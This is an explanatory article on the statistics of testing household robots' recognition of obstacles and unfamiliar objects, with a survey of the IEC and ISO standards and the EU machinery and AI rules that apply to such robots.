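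The method also gives a margin of error, which depends heavily on how many trials the maker runs both in simulation and on a real robot. In the study's experiments, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%, so a maker that would otherwise need 100 would still have to run 75 to 80. The correction applies only to the mix of objects in the real trials, so if none of them includes a hearing aid, it can't correct the simulator's errors on hearing aids.

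## How much testing is enough, and what do the rules require?

A robot that passes every trial may still sometimes fail. Its maker can calculate how high the failure rate could be before the trials would probably have revealed it, then decide whether that rate is low enough for a robot used in thousands of homes. Standards and laws for household robots leave most of that decision to the maker.

### How much does a clean test prove?

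Let p be the chance that the robot fails when it encounters a hazard. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n once n is large.

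| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The robot that avoided all 24 obstacles on the Vacuum Wars course could therefore still hit up to 12% of such hazards. To show that the hit rate is below 1 in 1,000, a maker needs 2,995 passes with no hits.

The limit is the highest failure rate that fits the result reasonably well, not the most likely rate. A robot with 24 passes may fail far less often than 12% of the time. Its maker may have other evidence for this, such as results for an earlier version, but the 24 passes alone don't justify a stronger claim.

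One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the maker would need roughly 4,700 encounters to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the maker changes the software to fix the fault, it can't simply add new passes to the earlier count, because the change may have affected how the robot handles other objects.

A clean test result is even weaker evidence if the maker repeated the test until it got one. A robot that hits 10% of hazards has only an 8% chance of avoiding 24 in a row. If its maker runs a 24-hazard course ten times and publishes the best result, there is a 56% chance that the published run will be clean.

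### Three thousand runs past the same cable

A maker could drive a robot past one black cable in one room 3,000 times within a few weeks. If the robot recognises the cable the first time, it will probably do so every time, so the maker learns little from the later runs. The maker also wouldn't find out from them whether the robot misses white cables on white rugs.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a maker tests k objects m times each, the runs are worth roughly

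k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent encounters. Here r is the correlation between results for the same object. It is 0 if one run reveals nothing about the next and 1 if an object always gives the same result. The table uses an invented r of 0.5.

| Test | Total runs | Worth about | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects, 300 runs each | 3,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 objects, 30 runs each | 3,000 | 194 | 1.5% |
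| 1,000 objects, 3 runs each | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% |

This is only a rough guide, because the maker can't estimate r from a test without failures. A few repeats with each object are still useful, since a robot may avoid an object from one direction and hit it from another. After that, the maker learns more from testing a new object than from another run with an old one.

The number of homes tested matters too, because a thousand objects in one flat all lie on the same few floors under the same lamps. A problem that affects 5% of homes has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of 59 randomly chosen homes, if the test would expose it there. The chance may be much lower in employees' homes, which are probably more alike.

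### From a failure rate to ruined rugs

Suppose a maker has sold a million robot vacuums. As in the earlier invented example, one household in ten has four pet accidents a year in the robot's path, which makes 400,000 encounters a year. Multiplying that by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures per year.

| Failure rate | Failures a year in the whole fleet | Chance of at least one in an affected household |
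|---|---|---|
| 12% | 48,000 | 40% |
| 1% | 4,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.4% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a dog owner in one of these households would see a failure once every 250 years on average, but the maker's robots would together fail more than once a day.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. A maker could compensate 400 customers for soiled rugs, but injuries to 400 children would be intolerable. To expect only one failure a year in this fleet, the maker would need a failure rate of 1 in 400,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.2 million passes, and nobody can stage that many encounters with real objects.

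For serious harm, a maker therefore needs safeguards that work even if the camera recognises nothing, such as a bumper or a guard around the blades. Suppose a mower's camera misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and its bumper fails to detect 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, both miss 1 in 100,000. The maker could support these figures with about 3,000 camera tests and 300 bumper tests without a miss, instead of 300,000 tests of the whole machine. But a small hedgehog in the dark may be hard for the camera to see and too light for the bumper to detect, so both could miss hedgehogs much more often than 1 time in 100,000.

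### Letting customers find the rest

A maker can release new software to a small share of its robots first and watch for problems before sending it to the rest. In the invented fleet, 1% of the robots would encounter about 308 piles of waste in four weeks. If the new software had a 1% chance of failing at each pile, the maker could expect about three failures, with a 95% chance of at least one. Updating every robot at once would cause about 300 failures in the same period.

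The maker also has to find out about the failures. If owners report only one failure in ten, the chance of receiving even one report in those four weeks falls to 27%. Four weeks without a complaint would then be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. A mower maker that tried out an update in winter would also learn almost nothing about how the mower handles hedgehogs, because they hibernate.

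Reports from the field are still valuable because customers' homes are so varied, but relying on them means that customers experience the robot's failures. With a vacuum, the maker can ask for volunteers and promise to pay for any damage. This is harder to justify with a mower, which could injure a hedgehog or a neighbour's child who never agreed to take part.

A safer first step is to run the new detector in the background while the old one still steers the robot. When the two disagree, a person can check the picture if the owner has agreed to share it. This doesn't disrupt the owner's use of the robot, but it won't reveal hazards that both detectors miss.

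### Standards for measuring robots

Standards are published agreements on how to build or test something, and makers generally don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published two standards for measuring how well household robots work.

IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), also called IEC 62849, applies to indoor robots on wheels or tracks, up to 1.75 metres tall and 70 centimetres wide. It therefore leaves out mowers and walking humanoids, and it explicitly excludes floor-cleaning robots. The 2025 edition added tests of obstacle avoidance and of the effects of lighting. None of the listed tests involves unfamiliar objects, and the committee has left AI and reliability to a future version.

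Some of its rules would be useful in any test. The tester has to use at least three robots of the same model, report the software version and leave the software unchanged during a set of tests. Test conditions are much tidier than in a home. The floor is usually smooth, level pine laminate, and the light is normally between 150 and 250 lux.

The number of runs is also small. To establish that a robot can climb over a strip of a certain height, the tester needs three successful crossings in a row from each of three starting positions. Even if all nine crossings were independent, the robot's true failure rate could still be 28%. Nine crossings may be enough to compare how well robots climb, but they would be far too few to show that a robot rarely hits a hazard.

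The counterpart for robot vacuums is IEC's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020), or IEC/ASTM 62885-7, which covers dry-cleaning robots. Its tests include debris removal from hard floors and carpets, fibre removal from carpets, and energy use. The amended version, IEC's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2022), has the same scope. Both this standard and IEC 62849 describe how to measure performance but set no safety or performance requirements.

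### Standards for safety

ISO 13482 is a safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO has been revising it. A draft was open for comments and voting from August to November 2024, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2024). By June 2026, the final draft, ISO's *Robotics*, was in its approval phase.

The new edition will apply to service robots in personal and commercial use, which should include at least some household robots with arms. It covers physical contact between robots and people, and functional safety, meaning that the parts responsible for safety work reliably. CEN's *Robotics* (2024), the European standards committee's version of the draft, contains no requirements for robots that travel in road traffic or carry people. ISO's summary includes nothing about tests with unfamiliar objects, but it is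 too short to list every requirement.

UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A certification company can check a robot against it, and the resulting mark may matter to shops and insurers. As with the ISO standard, a certificate doesn't show how often a robot recognises unfamiliar objects unless the test report gives that figure.

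### Does the Machinery Regulation cover a robot vacuum?

A law, unlike a voluntary standard, binds every maker that sells products it covers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use insofar as the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment apply to them. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it is probably excluded. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes robot mowers and gives a European safety standard for them, EN 50636-2-107. It also includes service robots, but whether the regulation covers a laundry-folding robot is less clear, because its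 maker might argue that it is a household appliance.

The regulation's central duty, as summarised by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, is that makers may sell a machine only if it meets the safety conditions when it is properly installed and maintained, and used as intended or under conditions the maker can reasonably foresee. A maker can easily foresee a cat on the lawn. The duty covers how safely the machine must behave in that case, but it doesn't prescribe a test with a cat, a number of runs or a set of unfamiliar objects.

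The text gives wild animals weaker protection. The introduction to the European Union's regulation mentions protecting people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property. That category includes farm animals but not wild animals such as hedgehogs. The introduction also mentions the environment, but only "where applicable".

### The AI Act after the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act seems more likely to require recognition testing, because it requires accuracy and robustness from AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for AI built into products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and narrowed them.

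An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the product. Under the new definition, a safety component either is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or endangers them if it fails. Software that serves only convenience, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count.

A vacuum's pet-waste detector looks like a convenience feature. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* concludes that most smart-home appliances will not be classed as high-risk if their purpose is comfort or efficiency and a failure would cause only discomfort or higher energy bills. The firm was commenting on the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published in May, before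 the Omnibus became law.

A feature can be a safety component even if its maker describes it as something else. The European Commission gives the example of a lift whose AI controls the doors and detects obstacles. The software may be intended for efficiency, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. By the same reasoning, a mower's camera software could be a safety component even if the maker advertises it as a way to protect garden toys. This would be hard to argue if a malfunction endangered only hedgehogs, since a wild animal is neither a person nor, usually, anyone's property.

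The requirement for an outside assessment excludes more robots, because an assessment doesn't count if the only reason for it is a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This probably keeps most robot vacuums out of the high-risk category.

For machinery, the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties out of the AI Act. The Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on testing, robustness, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Makers of some robot mowers may therefore have to systematically collect reports on how their products perform after sale. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It is too early to tell if the requirements will include any test with unfamiliar objects.

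The Omnibus also lets EU countries permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery before sale. That could help a maker test a mower in many gardens, but the provision doesn't require such trials.

The rules also differ in who checks the robot.

| Rule | Household robots covered | Test with unfamiliar objects | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62849 | Indoor robots on wheels or tracks, except floor cleaners | None in its list of tests | The maker or a laboratory |
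| IEC/ASTM 62885-7 | Dry-cleaning robot vacuums | None in its summary | The maker or a laboratory |
| ISO 13482, final draft | Service robots for personal use | None in its summary | The maker or a certification company |
| Machinery Regulation | Robot mowers, but probably not vacuums with Wi-Fi | None prescribed | Usually the maker |
| AI Act | Probably few | General duties only, from August 2028 | Whoever checks the product under its own law |

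As an exception, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess a short list of products, including safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Lawyers could argue about whether that description covers a detector that learns only at the factory and changes only when the maker sends an update. If it doesn't, a mower maker may be able to assess its own recognition software, and the authorities would check it only after the mower is on sale.

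### Hazards that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, addresses unfamiliar situations more directly. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a car's software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. It sorts situations into four groups, by whether the maker knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. For a robot vacuum, the groups might look like this.

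| | Robot behaves safely | Robot causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maker knows about it | It avoids a shoe | It drives over a white cable on a white rug |
| Maker doesn't know about it | It avoids a strange toy that nobody tested | It drives over a hearing aid that nobody tested |

The maker tries to reduce both groups in the right-hand column. It already knows about the white cable, so it can fix that problem. To find the hearing aid, it has to search in varied and unusual conditions, and each discovery moves a hazard from the bottom row to the top one. It continues until it can justify the remaining risk. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so the maker of a household robot doesn't have to follow it, but can still use its method.

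A maker can estimate how likely the next object is to be of a kind it hasn't recorded. The Good–Turing method, from statistics, divides the number of kinds recorded exactly once by the total number of objects recorded. If a maker records 20,000 objects on the floors of its test homes, and 60 kinds appear only once, then about 60/20,000, or 0.3%, of the next objects should be of a new kind.

If a million customers each left ten more objects on the floor in a month, about 30,000 of those objects would be new to the maker. Most would be harmless, and the robot would avoid some of the others. The estimate assumes that the test homes resemble the customers' homes. Even so, the maker can check its progress by tracking how quickly it finds new kinds of object. If it finds them as quickly in the latest test homes as it did in the first ones, many remain to be found.
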